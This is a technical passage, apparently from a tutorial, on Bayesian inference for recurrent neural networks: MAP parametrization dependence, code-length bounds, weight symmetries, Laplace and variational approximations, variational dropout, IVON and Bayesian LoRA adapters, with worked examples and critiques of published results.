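For continuous weights, the meaning of "flat" depends on how the programmer has written the network. Let $w$ take any value between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior. On the same five symbols the likelihood is highest at the end of the range, $w=-1$, so the MAP prediction is 0.27 as before. Now suppose the program stores an unrestricted number $v$ and computes $w = \tanh(v)$, a common way to keep a recurrent weight within bounds. The prior belief about $w$ is unchanged, but a density over $v$ has an extra factor:

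$$p(v \mid D) = p(w\mid D)\,\frac{dw}{dv} = p(w \mid D)\,(1-w^2).$$

The factor is zero at $w=-1$. The highest density over $v$ corresponds to $w\approx -0.28$, and the MAP prediction for + becomes 0.65. The network, the beliefs and the data are all the same, and only the choice of stored number has changed. The posterior predictive is 0.64 in both versions, because an integral takes the change of variable into account. (It is a coincidence that one of the MAP predictions falls so close to it.)

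Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) show in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that a suitable reparametrization of a model can make any weight setting the MAP estimate. So the weights found by training with weight decay are the most probable only for the chosen parametrization. The paper also tries finding the most probable function, which does not depend on the parametrization. But for neural networks this objective has trivial solutions with infinite density, and its optimum need not be closer to the posterior average than the ordinary MAP estimate is. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) uses a coin example to show the same dependence and defines a version of MAP that avoids it.

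The three-valued example avoids the problem because its posterior assigns probabilities to the weights themselves, and relabelling the values cannot change those probabilities. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) argues on these grounds that the difficulty is subtle and that a sensible discretisation removes it in any given application. Someone still has to choose the grid for a network with millions of weights.

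Unlike a point estimate, a full posterior can be updated as new data arrive. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, write Bayes' rule in two equivalent forms. The first multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the data, and the second uses the current posterior as the prior for the next observation. Here is the second form applied to the five symbols, again with equal priors.

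| Symbol | Its probability beforehand, averaged over the posterior so far | Bits, $-\log_2$ of that probability | Posterior afterwards for $w=-1$, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| + | 0.731 | 0.45 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| − | 0.296 | 1.76 | 0.563, 0.303, 0.134 |
| + | 0.331 | 1.60 | 0.457, 0.246, 0.296 |
| + | 0.844 | 0.24 | 0.477, 0.213, 0.309 |

The first two symbols give no information about $w$, because every weight gives the same prediction until the previous state is nonzero. The third symbol, −, is strong evidence against $w=1$, but the fourth, +, offsets much of it.

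Each update needs the current state under all three weights, because the network computes the next forecast from that state. Someone who kept only the estimate $w=-1$ could not update the posterior when a sixth symbol arrives. If that symbol is +, the posterior becomes 0.222, 0.269 and 0.509, and the maximum-likelihood estimate jumps from −1 to 1.

### The same comparison in bits

Log loss also measures message length. A code can use $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains this correspondence between probabilities and code lengths, ignoring the rounding to whole bits.

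With the best weight, $w=-1$, the five symbols take $-\log_2 0.0433 = 4.53$ bits to encode. Averaged over the three weights, their probability is $0.0907/3 = 0.0302$, so they take 5.05 bits, which is also the sum of the bits column in the last table. The mixture takes about half a bit more because the weight is not known in advance.

That price has a ceiling. The evidence $p(D)$ is a sum over weights of $p(w)\,p(D\mid w)$, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every $w$

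$$-\log_2 p(D) \;\le\; -\log_2 p(D\mid w) + \log_2\frac{1}{p(w)}.$$

With three equally likely weights, the extra code length never exceeds $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, no matter how long the data are. For the ten sequences it is 1.57 bits in a message of about 47 bits, or 0.03 bits per symbol.

The 4.53-bit code length is the one given by whichever weight turns out best, and the receiver doesn't know which weight that is. Giving each of the 32 possible five-symbol sequences its probability under its own best weight yields a total of 1.71. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so any code must use more bits for some sequences than they would need under their own best weights.

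A fair measure of message length for a single weight counts the bits for sending the weight and then the data. With equal priors, the shortest such two-part message takes $1.58 + 4.53 = 6.11$ bits, a full bit more than the mixture. When the prior is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the two-part messages for $w=-1$, 0 and 1 take 6.85, 6.43 and 7.48 bits. The MAP estimate over a list of weights is always the weight with the shortest two-part message, here $w=0$. With this prior, the mixture takes 5.27 bits. It is never longer than the best two-part message, because it doesn't use bits to specify one weight when several could explain the data. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) restates a result of Aitchison's from 1975: if the prior correctly describes how often each weight is the true one, no code has a smaller average extra length than the mixture, relative to the true weight's code.

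A uniform prior over $d$ three-valued weights allows up to $1.58d$ extra bits, the number needed to write the weights down, which looks alarming for a large network. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) measured 29 large language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, and found that up to 51.5% of the weights were zero. A prior that gives zero that probability lowers the number to about 1.48 bits per weight.

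Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, give a more useful bound, which also covers continuous weights, where any single setting has prior probability zero. The mixture's extra loss depends on the total prior probability of the settings whose predictions are close to the truth. If a large share of weight settings gives nearly the same forecasts, the extra loss is small, even with far more weights than data points. Their theorem assumes that some setting describes the source exactly. They argue that it applies to trained networks because stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics samples from the posterior, but this is true only in the limit of small steps and long runs.

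### Why enumeration stops here

With $d$ three-valued weights there are $3^d$ settings. A computer that scores a billion settings per second would get through every setting of 20 weights in 3.5 seconds, but would need nearly 400 years for 40 weights. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) studies three-valued language models, some of them recurrent, that have about 60,000 parameters and are small enough for a microcontroller. With 60,000 three-valued weights, the number of settings would be $3^{60{,}000}$, which has 28,628 digits.

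With continuous weights the sum becomes an integral, and the integral would be easy if the posterior were Gaussian. It would be Gaussian if the log-likelihood were a quadratic function of the weights, as it is in linear regression with Gaussian noise. In a recurrent network the same weight acts at every step, so the state contains powers of it. In the example,

$$h_4 = 1 - w + w^2 + w^3,$$

and the forecast then passes this through the logistic function. Between −1 and 1 the likelihood falls from 0.043 at the left end to 0.019 near $w = 0.2$, then climbs back to 0.028 at the right end. With a uniform prior, the posterior has the same shape. A Gaussian centred in the interval would put the most probability where this posterior has the least.

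A further complication is that different weight settings can give the same forecasts. Suppose a network has one hidden unit with an input weight $u$ and an output weight $v$, so that $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + u x_t)$ and the score for + is $v h_t$. Changing the signs of both $u$ and $v$ changes the sign of the state at every step but leaves the score, and therefore every forecast, the same. With several hidden units, we can also renumber them. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that the rows and columns of the recurrent matrix must then be reordered in the same way, since each unit both sends and receives the state. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) proves that such reorderings leave the outputs unchanged in recurrent networks with several layers.

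Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, counted $2^n n!$ combinations of these sign changes and reorderings for a recurrent network with $n$ hidden units and an activation function like tanh. They also proved the converse, that two networks with the same input-output behaviour must be related by one of these combinations, apart from exceptional weight settings. The proof covers networks that start from a zero state and have no gates or constant terms. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* they extended it to any starting state, which must then undergo the same sign changes and reordering as the weights. The two operations also leave the input-output behaviour of an LSTM unchanged, although the converse is not proved there.

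The number of equivalent weight settings grows quickly with the number of units, starting from 8 for two units. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives $1.31\times10^{254}$ for a hidden layer of 128 units in a feedforward tanh network, where the same formula applies. For a simple recurrent layer of 650 tanh units, the number has 1,744 digits.

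If the prior treats all the copies alike, as an independent Gaussian with the same variance for every weight does, they all have the same posterior density, as *Connecting the Dots* (2024) points out. The posterior therefore has an enormous number of equally high peaks, and the MAP estimate is never unique. This doesn't affect the MAP prediction, because every copy predicts the same thing, but it does make the mean of the weights a poor choice. In the one-unit network, $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$ are equally probable, so the exact posterior mean of each weight is zero, and a network with those weights gives every symbol a probability of 0.5 whatever it has read. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) finds that an approximation with a single peak can settle between equivalent peaks in this way and predict worse as a result. An approximation that stays close to one copy avoids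 this problem.

The copies don't harm an exact posterior predictive either. Wiese and colleagues prove that sampling one representative from each set of equivalent settings is enough to compute it, so the task is smaller than the number of peaks suggests. The copies also help slightly with code length. A recurrent matrix for 128 units with three-valued weights has 16,384 entries, which take about 26,000 bits to write down, and up to 844 of those bits only specify which copy it is.

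More data does not remove the copies either. Duffield and colleagues describe the posterior as shrinking to a single point as the data grow, as it did with ten sequences and one weight. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that this fails for feedforward networks with one hidden layer and more units than the task requires. The spare units can share the work of a needed one in any proportion without changing the function or the weight-decay penalty. Even with unlimited data, the posterior over weights stays spread over all these ways of sharing the work, while the posterior over predictions narrows to a point. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, worked out a related case by hand, a feedforward network that computes only $y = \beta x$ but spreads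 $\beta$ over $M$ hidden units. With one unit the posterior is shaped like a butterfly, and as $M$ grows each weight's variance approaches its prior variance. When $M$ is large, someone looking at individual weights would conclude that the network had learned almost nothing from the data, even though the data had determined $\beta$.

So a wide posterior over weights is poor evidence that averaging will change the forecast. Some of the width may still reflect real differences between networks, since recurrent networks trained on the same task can develop different internal dynamics. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) finds that changing task complexity moves the variation in weights and in dynamics in opposite directions, while changing network size moves both in the same direction.

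## Approximating the posterior with a Gaussian or with dropout

The posterior over a recurrent network's weights has a huge number of peaks and no simple shape, yet in practice most people approximate it with a Gaussian, mainly to save storage. A Gaussian that treats the weights as independent needs only two numbers per weight, a mean and a variance, and we can sample as many networks from it as we have the compute to run. The Laplace approximation uses the trained weights as the means and gets the variances from the curvature of the posterior around them, while variational inference learns both by gradient descent. Dropout adds almost no overhead, and some researchers regard it as a crude form of variational inference.

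### The Laplace approximation

At the MAP estimate $\hat w$ the energy $U$ has a minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first term that matters in a Taylor expansion is quadratic:

$$U(w)\approx U(\hat w)+\tfrac12\,(w-\hat w)^\top H\,(w-\hat w).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $U$ at $\hat w$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-U}$, so the approximation is a Gaussian with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. The procedure has three steps:

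1. Train the network with weight decay until it reaches $\hat w$.
2. Go through the training data once more to estimate $H$.
3. Predict, either by drawing weight settings from the Gaussian and averaging their forecasts or by linearising the network around $\hat w$.

According to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), the method's main advantage is that it avoids training a network with random weights, which is hard to do well.

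The difficulty is the size of $H$, which has 46 trillion entries for the 6.8 million recurrent weights of the 650-unit LSTM. Sampling from the resulting Gaussian takes time proportional to $d^3$. If training stopped short of a minimum, the exact $H$ can also have negative curvature in some directions, where the Gaussian would need a negative variance. People therefore replace the likelihood's part of $H$ with the Fisher information, an average of products of gradients that never has negative curvature, and then simplify it further. The version that needs the least computation and memory keeps only the diagonal. According to Duffield and colleagues, this takes one pass through the data and $d$ extra numbers, but it needs a separate gradient for every example in a batch, so it may require smaller batches than training did.

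A better choice, K-FAC, keeps the correlations within each layer. It approximates a layer's block of the Fisher matrix by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the activations entering the layer and one from the gradients at its output (*Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021). For one 650-unit LSTM layer, the full block has about 11 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have 8.5 million. In a feedforward layer, the factorisation is exact for a single example because the gradient is the outer product of an output vector and an input vector. A recurrent layer's gradient is a sum of such products, one per time step, and squaring it produces cross terms between steps that have no such simple form. James Martens and colleagues published a version for recurrent networks in 2018, three years after the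 original.

Linearising the network avoids sampling weights. It approximates the scores for the next symbol as linear functions of the weights near $\hat w$, with Jacobian $J$, so the scores have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $J H^{-1} J^\top$. One samples scores from this distribution and applies the softmax to each sample. This needs only one hidden state, but $J$ has a row for every possible next symbol. With 10,000 words and 6.8 million weights, $J$ has 68 billion entries for each forecast. The method therefore suits a recurrent classifier with two labels far better than a language model.

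### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. The posterior contains the unknown evidence $p(D)$, but substituting Bayes' rule separates it out:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big)=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{F(q)}+\log p(D).$$

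The last term does not depend on $q$, so minimising $F$, the free energy, also minimises the divergence on the left. That divergence is never negative, so $F$ can never fall below $-\log p(D)$. In the coding terms of the one-weight example, it is an upper limit on the length of the mixture's message. The first part of $F$ is the average loss over networks drawn from $q$, and the second charges for moving away from the prior. For a Gaussian $q$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\alpha^2$, the charge per weight is

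$$\log\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{2\alpha^2}-\frac12.$$

The $\mu^2$ term is weight decay, and the logarithm rewards keeping $\sigma$ wide.

Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, minimises $F$ in a loop:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon$ for every weight and set $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$.
2. Run the network on a batch with these weights and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $w$, as in ordinary training.
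3. Add the gradient of the KL term, then update $\mu$ using $g$ and $\sigma$ using $g\varepsilon$.

The factor $\varepsilon$ appears because $w$ changes by $\varepsilon$ when $\sigma$ increases by one. If moving $w$ in either direction raises the loss, $g$ and $\varepsilon$ tend to have the same sign, so $\sigma$ shrinks. With a mixture prior, the KL term has no closed form, so the same random draw is used to estimate it.

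The one-weight network shows how the two Gaussians differ. If $w$ can take any value and has a standard Gaussian prior, and the data are still + + − + +, the exact posterior is broad and lopsided, with its peak at −1.27 and a long plateau that reaches past +1. The table gives the probability that the next symbol is +, first from the network at the centre of each distribution and then averaged over that distribution.

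| | Centre | Standard deviation | At the centre | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | −0.31 (mean) | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Laplace, sampled | −1.27 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Laplace, linearised | −1.27 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Variational Gaussian | −0.15 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Both Gaussians are too narrow. The Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at the peak, so it gives positive weights a probability of 6% instead of the true 38%. Its sampled forecast is close to the right answer partly by luck, because about 19% of its draws fall below −2, where the posterior has less than 2% of its probability, and those networks nearly all predict +. The linearised forecast is no better than the MAP network's, because the score for + is almost flat in $w$ at the MAP weight. The variational Gaussian comes within 0.13 nats of the posterior in the KL divergence it minimises.

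That divergence penalises $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has little, but only lightly for missing a region where the posterior has some. Variational posteriors therefore tend to be narrow and to cover only one peak.

The usual Gaussian also treats every weight as independent. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, relax this by writing each weight matrix as a product $AB^\top$ of two thin matrices and fitting independent Gaussians to the entries of $A$ and $B$. Weights that share a row or column of the factors then vary together. They tested this on two-layer LSTMs that forecast air pollution in Beijing, with the following averages over four runs.

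| | Mean absolute error | Coverage of the intervals | Telling Guangzhou from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 10.79 | – | 0.500 |
| Independent weights | 10.55 | 0.788 | 0.492 |
| Low-rank product | 10.63 | 0.790 | 0.710 |

The last column measures how well the disagreement between draws separates data from the two cities, where 0.5 is chance. Treating the weights as independent improved the forecasts slightly but still did not indicate that the Guangzhou data were unfamiliar. The trained network may be smaller than described, because two layers of 64 units with 15 inputs need about 53,500 parameters and only 33,000 are listed. A smaller network would affect the comparison of errors but not the comparison between the two posteriors.

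### One draw per segment, one penalty per data set

When Bayes by Backprop trains a recurrent network, an estimate from one draw of the weights must use that draw at every time step, because the free energy contains $\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]$, in which a single $w$ produces every hidden state and every forecast. In the one-weight network, the first symbol enters the third state with coefficient $w^2$, which averages $\mu^2+\sigma^2=0.83$ under the variational Gaussian above. With a fresh draw at each step, the coefficient would be the product of two independent draws and would average $\mu^2=0.02$, so on average the first symbol would contribute almost nothing to the third state. For a text cut into segments, Fortunato and colleagues use one draw for a whole batch of segments.

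The second detail is that the KL term counts each weight once, however long the sequence, because a weight used at 20 time steps is still one unknown number with one prior. With $B$ batches of long sequences, each cut into $C$ segments, a pass through the data has $CB$ updates. Fortunato and colleagues multiply the KL term by $1/(CB)$ in each update, so that a full pass counts it once.

The size of the possible mistake is easy to work out. With 929,000 training words and 400 words per update, a pass has about 2,300 updates. A program that added the full KL term to each one would fit the posterior for a corpus of 400 words. If it also added the term at every time step, the corpus would shrink to 20 words. (If the software reports a mean loss per word, the share is $1/N$, as for the log prior.)

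Toure and Stephens recommend starting from one of these values and then tuning it on validation data. The tuned weight acts like a temperature on the likelihood, and forecasts from Gaussian approximations can be quite sensitive to it.

### The Penn Treebank experiment

Fortunato and colleagues started from the LSTM language model that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals published in 2014, which has two layers of 650 units. They removed its dropout, trained it with Bayes by Backprop, and tuned the prior, the learning rate and its decay. The results, all from before 2018, are test perplexities on the Penn Treebank. The second column gives results with dynamic evaluation, in which the network keeps training on the test text it has already predicted.

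| | Test | Test with dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 82.1 | 77.1 |
| Bayes by Backprop, posterior mean | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| With posterior sharpening | at most 74.8 | at most 69.8 |

Posterior sharpening adapts the weights to each batch. It draws weights $\varphi$ from the usual Gaussian, computes the gradient of the batch's loss at $\varphi$, and draws the final weights from a narrow Gaussian (standard deviation 0.02) centred one gradient step away, with a learned step size for each weight. The step uses the words the network has to predict, so the method adds a second KL term to account for that information. The reported score also includes this term, so the perplexities are upper limits. Sharpening mainly sped up early learning. After one pass through the data, the perplexity was 227 with sharpening and 258 without it. The final gain was about 0.01 nats per word. Training ran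 at 0.4 times the speed of the original network, compared with 0.7 times for plain Bayes by Backprop.

Fortunato and colleagues also used the posterior to find which weights mattered. They ranked the weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and could set about 80% of them to zero, starting with the lowest, with little effect on validation perplexity.

The experiment on unfamiliar text is harder to interpret. Fortunato and colleagues reversed the word order of the 80,000-word test set and measured how much the average entropy of each model's predictions increased. The Bayesian network's entropy rose by about 0.67 nats per word with ten samples and slightly less than 0.65 with the posterior mean. The dropout networks' entropy rose by less than 0.58 when averaged over random masks and less than 0.62 with dropout switched off. Fortunato and colleagues take a larger increase as a sign of better calibration,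 but the increase alone cannot establish that. A model that ignored context and predicted every word from its overall frequency would be reasonably calibrated in both directions, and its entropy would not increase at all. The Bayesian network's entropy on the reversed text is more informative. At 4.48 nats per word, it was well below the 6.33 nats of the word frequencies, so the network was still far too confident on text that made no sense.

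They also trained the LSTM of an image-captioning system this way. Its perplexity fell from 8.3 to 8.1, and its CIDER score, which measures agreement with human captions, rose from 89.8 to 96.0.

The 75.5 comes from the posterior mean alone, since averaging samples brought no significant gain. (Fortunato and colleagues call this the MAP estimate, but it is the peak of the fitted Gaussian, which can be far from the peak of the posterior, as the one-weight example shows.) The method improved training, but other training improvements helped as much. In 2019, Kong, Melis and colleagues reported in *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* that an ordinary LSTM with 512 units per layer, trained with dropout and sharing one matrix between its input and output words, reached a test perplexity of 74.0. Without the sharing, the same network reached only 84.5. The gain over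 dropout in 2017 was real, but it depended on a baseline that people soon overtook without Bayesian methods.

Variational LSTMs are still used when the goal is to obtain uncertainty estimates. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (2026), for example, fits one as a surrogate model to predict how a nonlinear system responds over time to an excitation, and uses the posterior over the weights to express the model's uncertainty.

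### Dropout with a repeated mask

Ordinary dropout picks a new set of units to switch off at every time step. People found that doing this to the connections between time steps harmed recurrent networks, apparently because the noise built up over long sequences, and they restricted dropout to the inputs and outputs. Gal and Ghahramani derived a different recipe from variational inference. For each row $w_k$ of a weight matrix they choose

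$$q(w_k)=p\,\mathcal N(w_k;0,\sigma^2 I)+(1-p)\,\mathcal N(w_k;m_k,\sigma^2 I),$$

with a very small $\sigma$. A draw from this distribution is, in effect, the row $m_k$ with probability $1-p$ and a row of zeros with probability $p$, and zeroing a row is the same as dropping the unit that feeds it. The KL term reduces to weight decay on $m_k$, plus constants. The weights must stay fixed through the sequence, as before, so the mask must stay fixed too. The procedure is therefore:

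1. For each training sequence, pick one random mask for the inputs, one for the recurrent connections and one for the outputs.
2. Apply the same masks at every time step and train with weight decay.
3. At test time, either use one network with suitably scaled weights or run the network many times with random masks and average the forecasts (Monte Carlo dropout).

The masks also apply to words. If a mask drops "the", it drops every "the" in the sequence, so "the dog and the cat" can become "dog and cat" but never "dog and the cat".

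Variational dropout adds little training time. A medium-sized LSTM processed 4,700 words per second with it, against 5,500 with ordinary dropout, and test perplexity fell from 82.7 to 79.7. For the large network, with 1,500 units per layer, perplexity fell from 78.4 to 75.0. A variant with separate masks for each LSTM gate processed only 2,700 words per second in the medium size but gained more from averaging. Averaging over 1,000 random masks lowered its perplexity from 79.7 to 78.6 for the medium network and from 75.2 to 73.4 for the large one. The larger of these gains is 0.024 nats per word and requires 1,000 passes over the text. On 5,000 film reviews, the variational LSTM was the only LSTM that did not overfit. Among GRUs, which are simpler gated networks, the one with the lowest test error used no dropout and stopped training after two passes.

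Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to inference. The older explanation of dropout is that it trains a huge collection of thinned networks that share weights, and that the test network approximates their average. Gal and Ghahramani concede in an appendix that this explanation also leads to Monte Carlo dropout. They argue for the Bayesian reading on the grounds that the ensemble explanation doesn't specify whether the ensemble is over units or over weights, so a repeated mask would have to be added as a separate assumption, whereas it follows from the Bayesian model. This is a good argument for the repeated mask. But Moon and colleagues, working on speech recognition, had arrived in parallel at a repeated mask on the LSTM's cell, so the Bayesian derivation wasn't the only way to reach one.

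The recipe can also work well without $q$ being close to the posterior, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Gal and Ghahramani fix $\sigma$ in advance and choose $p$ by its validation perplexity. Ten times more data would change the $m_k$, but each row would still be zero with probability $p$ unless someone retuned it. A posterior, by contrast, narrows as data accumulate in every direction that affects the forecasts. (Gal and Ghahramani note that one can optimise the dropout probabilities as part of the variational approximation, but that in practice people search over a grid.)

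Kong and colleagues proved that an earlier regularisation method, which replaced random words in the training text with other words, is also variational inference. Under its $q$, each word's vector has a probability $\gamma$ of being some other word's vector. The best values of $\gamma$ were between 0.1 and 0.3. After reading the corpus, it would be unreasonable to believe that "dog" has a 20% chance of having a different word's vector, so this $q$ looks much more like a useful kind of noise than like a state of knowledge.

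The predictions also suggest that $q$ approximates the posterior poorly. Using the mean of $q$ instead of its most probable value helped, and the improved method reached a test perplexity of 66.8 with 512 units per layer when it mixed vectors entry by entry. But drawing 20 samples at test time raised the validation perplexity from 74.5 to 89.8 for a 512-unit network and from 70.8 to 78.7 for a 1,024-unit one. Part of that increase comes from the scoring, since Kong and colleagues averaged log probabilities rather than probabilities. Still, networks drawn from a good approximation to the posterior should not predict so much worse than its mean.

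### Weights that change at every step

In *BARNN*, where each step has its own draw of the weights, Coscia, Welling and colleagues model the symbols and the weights together:

$$p(y_{0:T},w_{1:T})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{0:t-1},w_t)\,p(w_t).$$

At each step, a small extra network takes the latest symbol and hidden state and outputs a multiplier $\alpha_t$ for each layer. The layer's weights are then $\alpha_t\,\Omega\,(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\Omega$ is a matrix of ordinary trained weights and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The prior at each step is a Gaussian that approximates the average of these weight distributions over the training sequences.

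*BARNN* is a sensible way to build a noisy, adaptive network, but it doesn't approximate the posterior over $w$. The matrix $\Omega$ is a point estimate, and the standard deviation of each random weight equals the size of its mean, regardless of how much data there is. The free energy of a conventional Bayesian network has one KL term and $N$ log probabilities, so the data eventually outweigh the prior. *BARNN* has a KL term at every time step, so adding data doesn't change the balance. The KL term also vanishes if the extra network outputs the same multipliers for every sequence, so it penalizes adapting to the history rather than departing from a prior belief. The randomness that remains is closer to noise in the process than to uncertainty that more data would remove.

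Coscia and colleagues trained LSTMs on about 1.9 million molecules written as strings of characters, with four random starts for each method. *BARNN* generated valid molecules 95.1% of the time, against 94.6% for an LSTM with dropout and 93.0% for a plain one. Most of the errors were rings of atoms that were opened but never closed, and *BARNN* made 30% fewer of these than the dropout LSTM and 50% fewer than the plain one. Its molecules also matched the training data's distribution of molecular weights much more closely, with a distance of 2.5 against 10.4 and 12.3 for the other two. These gains are consistent with *BARNN*'s ability to adjust its weights to what it has just read.

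The other experiments used networks without recurrence, on artificial time series and on differential equations. On the equations, the error of the average forecast settled after about 30 samples. A single pass with the central weights gave a comparable error, so it was enough when the uncertainty wasn't needed.

### Variational optimisers

Bayes by Backprop learns $\sigma$ as a separate set of parameters, which is slow and often unstable in large networks. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2024, reads it off the optimiser instead. Adam, the standard optimiser, already keeps a running scale for each weight. IVON keeps a running estimate $h$ of the curvature of the average loss and sets the variance of each weight to

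$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{\lambda\,(h+\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay and $\lambda$ is an effective number of data points. With $\lambda=N$ this is the diagonal Laplace formula, except that the curvature is an average over draws from $q$ rather than the value at one point.

IVON avoids the extra computation that estimating curvature normally takes. It evaluates the gradient $g$ at randomly perturbed weights $w$ and estimates the curvature as $g\,(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$. For a quadratic loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, the gradient is $hw$, and the average of $hw(w-\mu)/\sigma^2$ is exactly $h$. This adds one multiplication per weight, so IVON takes the same amount of computation as Adam, as *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) notes.

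$\lambda$ controls the noise, and some users take advantage of this. For example, *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses a smaller $\lambda$ to make a language model's answers more varied during reinforcement learning.

IVON is not reliable everywhere. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested IVON on a network with 83 weights and 200 data points. IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random starts, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. The competing method produced a finite posterior every time, although IVON's best run fitted the training data better. Because the test was run by a competitor on a tiny feedforward problem without mini-batches, it is weak evidence about networks with millions of weights. But small recurrent networks on short series are a natural use for a posterior, and they are closer to this test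 than to a language model.

### Gaussian posteriors over adapters

A Gaussian over every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory and compute, so recent work puts one over only the weights of an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a trained matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. For one 1,300 by 2,600 LSTM matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 31,200 numbers, compared with 3.4 million in the full matrix. All the results below come from transformers, which process a sequence with attention rather than a recurrent state, but the method doesn't require a transformer.

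The Laplace version starts from a finished adapter. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes how to estimate the K-FAC Fisher matrix, add the prior's precision, invert the result, linearise the model and sample its scores. The adapter is trained without the prior, so strictly speaking the Gaussian is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, compared the Laplace version with two variational methods on Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights. One is BLoB, a form of Bayes by Backprop that treats only $A$ as random. The other trains the adapter with IVON and then deletes the 10% of its weights with the largest variance. The figures are averages over six sets of commonsense questions.

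| | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (AdamW) | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, K-FAC | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 76.4 | 19.9 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, mean | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON added 1.5 milliseconds to a 167-millisecond training step. In the two Laplace rows, the diagonal approximation cut accuracy on one set of science questions from 72.5% to 61.8%, while K-FAC cut it only to 71.5%. For both variational methods, most of the improvement in log loss came from using the posterior mean, which requires no extra computation at prediction time.

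On WinoGrande, one of the six sets, the model chooses between two answers, so giving each a probability of 50% yields a log loss of 0.69. On the small version of this set, the ordinary adapter was right 70% of the time but had a log loss of 3.27. Giving its chosen answer a probability of 70% every time would have scored about 0.61. The K-FAC Laplace approximation scored 0.60, BLoB 0.67, and IVON with samples 1.04. Much of the gain therefore comes from correcting extreme overconfidence, and rescaling the ordinary adapter's scores with a single number fitted on held-out questions might do that as well.

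There is more reason to use a posterior on questions unlike the training data, where *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) argues that such rescaling often becomes less effective. Cong and colleagues trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on college-level ones. Accuracy stayed near 42% for nearly every method, but calibration error fell from 34.2% with ordinary training to about 12% with K-FAC Laplace, BLoB or IVON. They did not compare these methods with a rescaled ordinary adapter.

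Fitting Gaussians to $A$ and $B$ doesn't give a Gaussian over the correction, because a product of two Gaussian variables has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Cong and colleagues list this as a limitation, while Toure and Stephens use the same product on purpose because it makes the weights vary together. *Bayesian-LoRA* passes the distribution through a normalising flow, a learned invertible transformation that can turn a Gaussian into other distributions.

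## Approximating the posterior with samples and ensembles

A Gaussian has the wrong shape for a recurrent network's posterior, and more computation does not fix that. A sampler assumes no shape and produces a list of weight settings that, in the long run, appear in proportion to their posterior probability. The forecast is the average of the predictions from these settings. Sampling takes far more storage than a Gaussian because each entry in the list is a full set of network weights.

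### Gradient descent with noise added

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, differs from ordinary training by one term. For a batch of $M$ out of $N$ training sequences, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\tilde g_t + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi_t, \qquad \tilde g_t = -\frac{N}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla\log p(D_m\mid w_t) - \nabla\log p(w_t).$$

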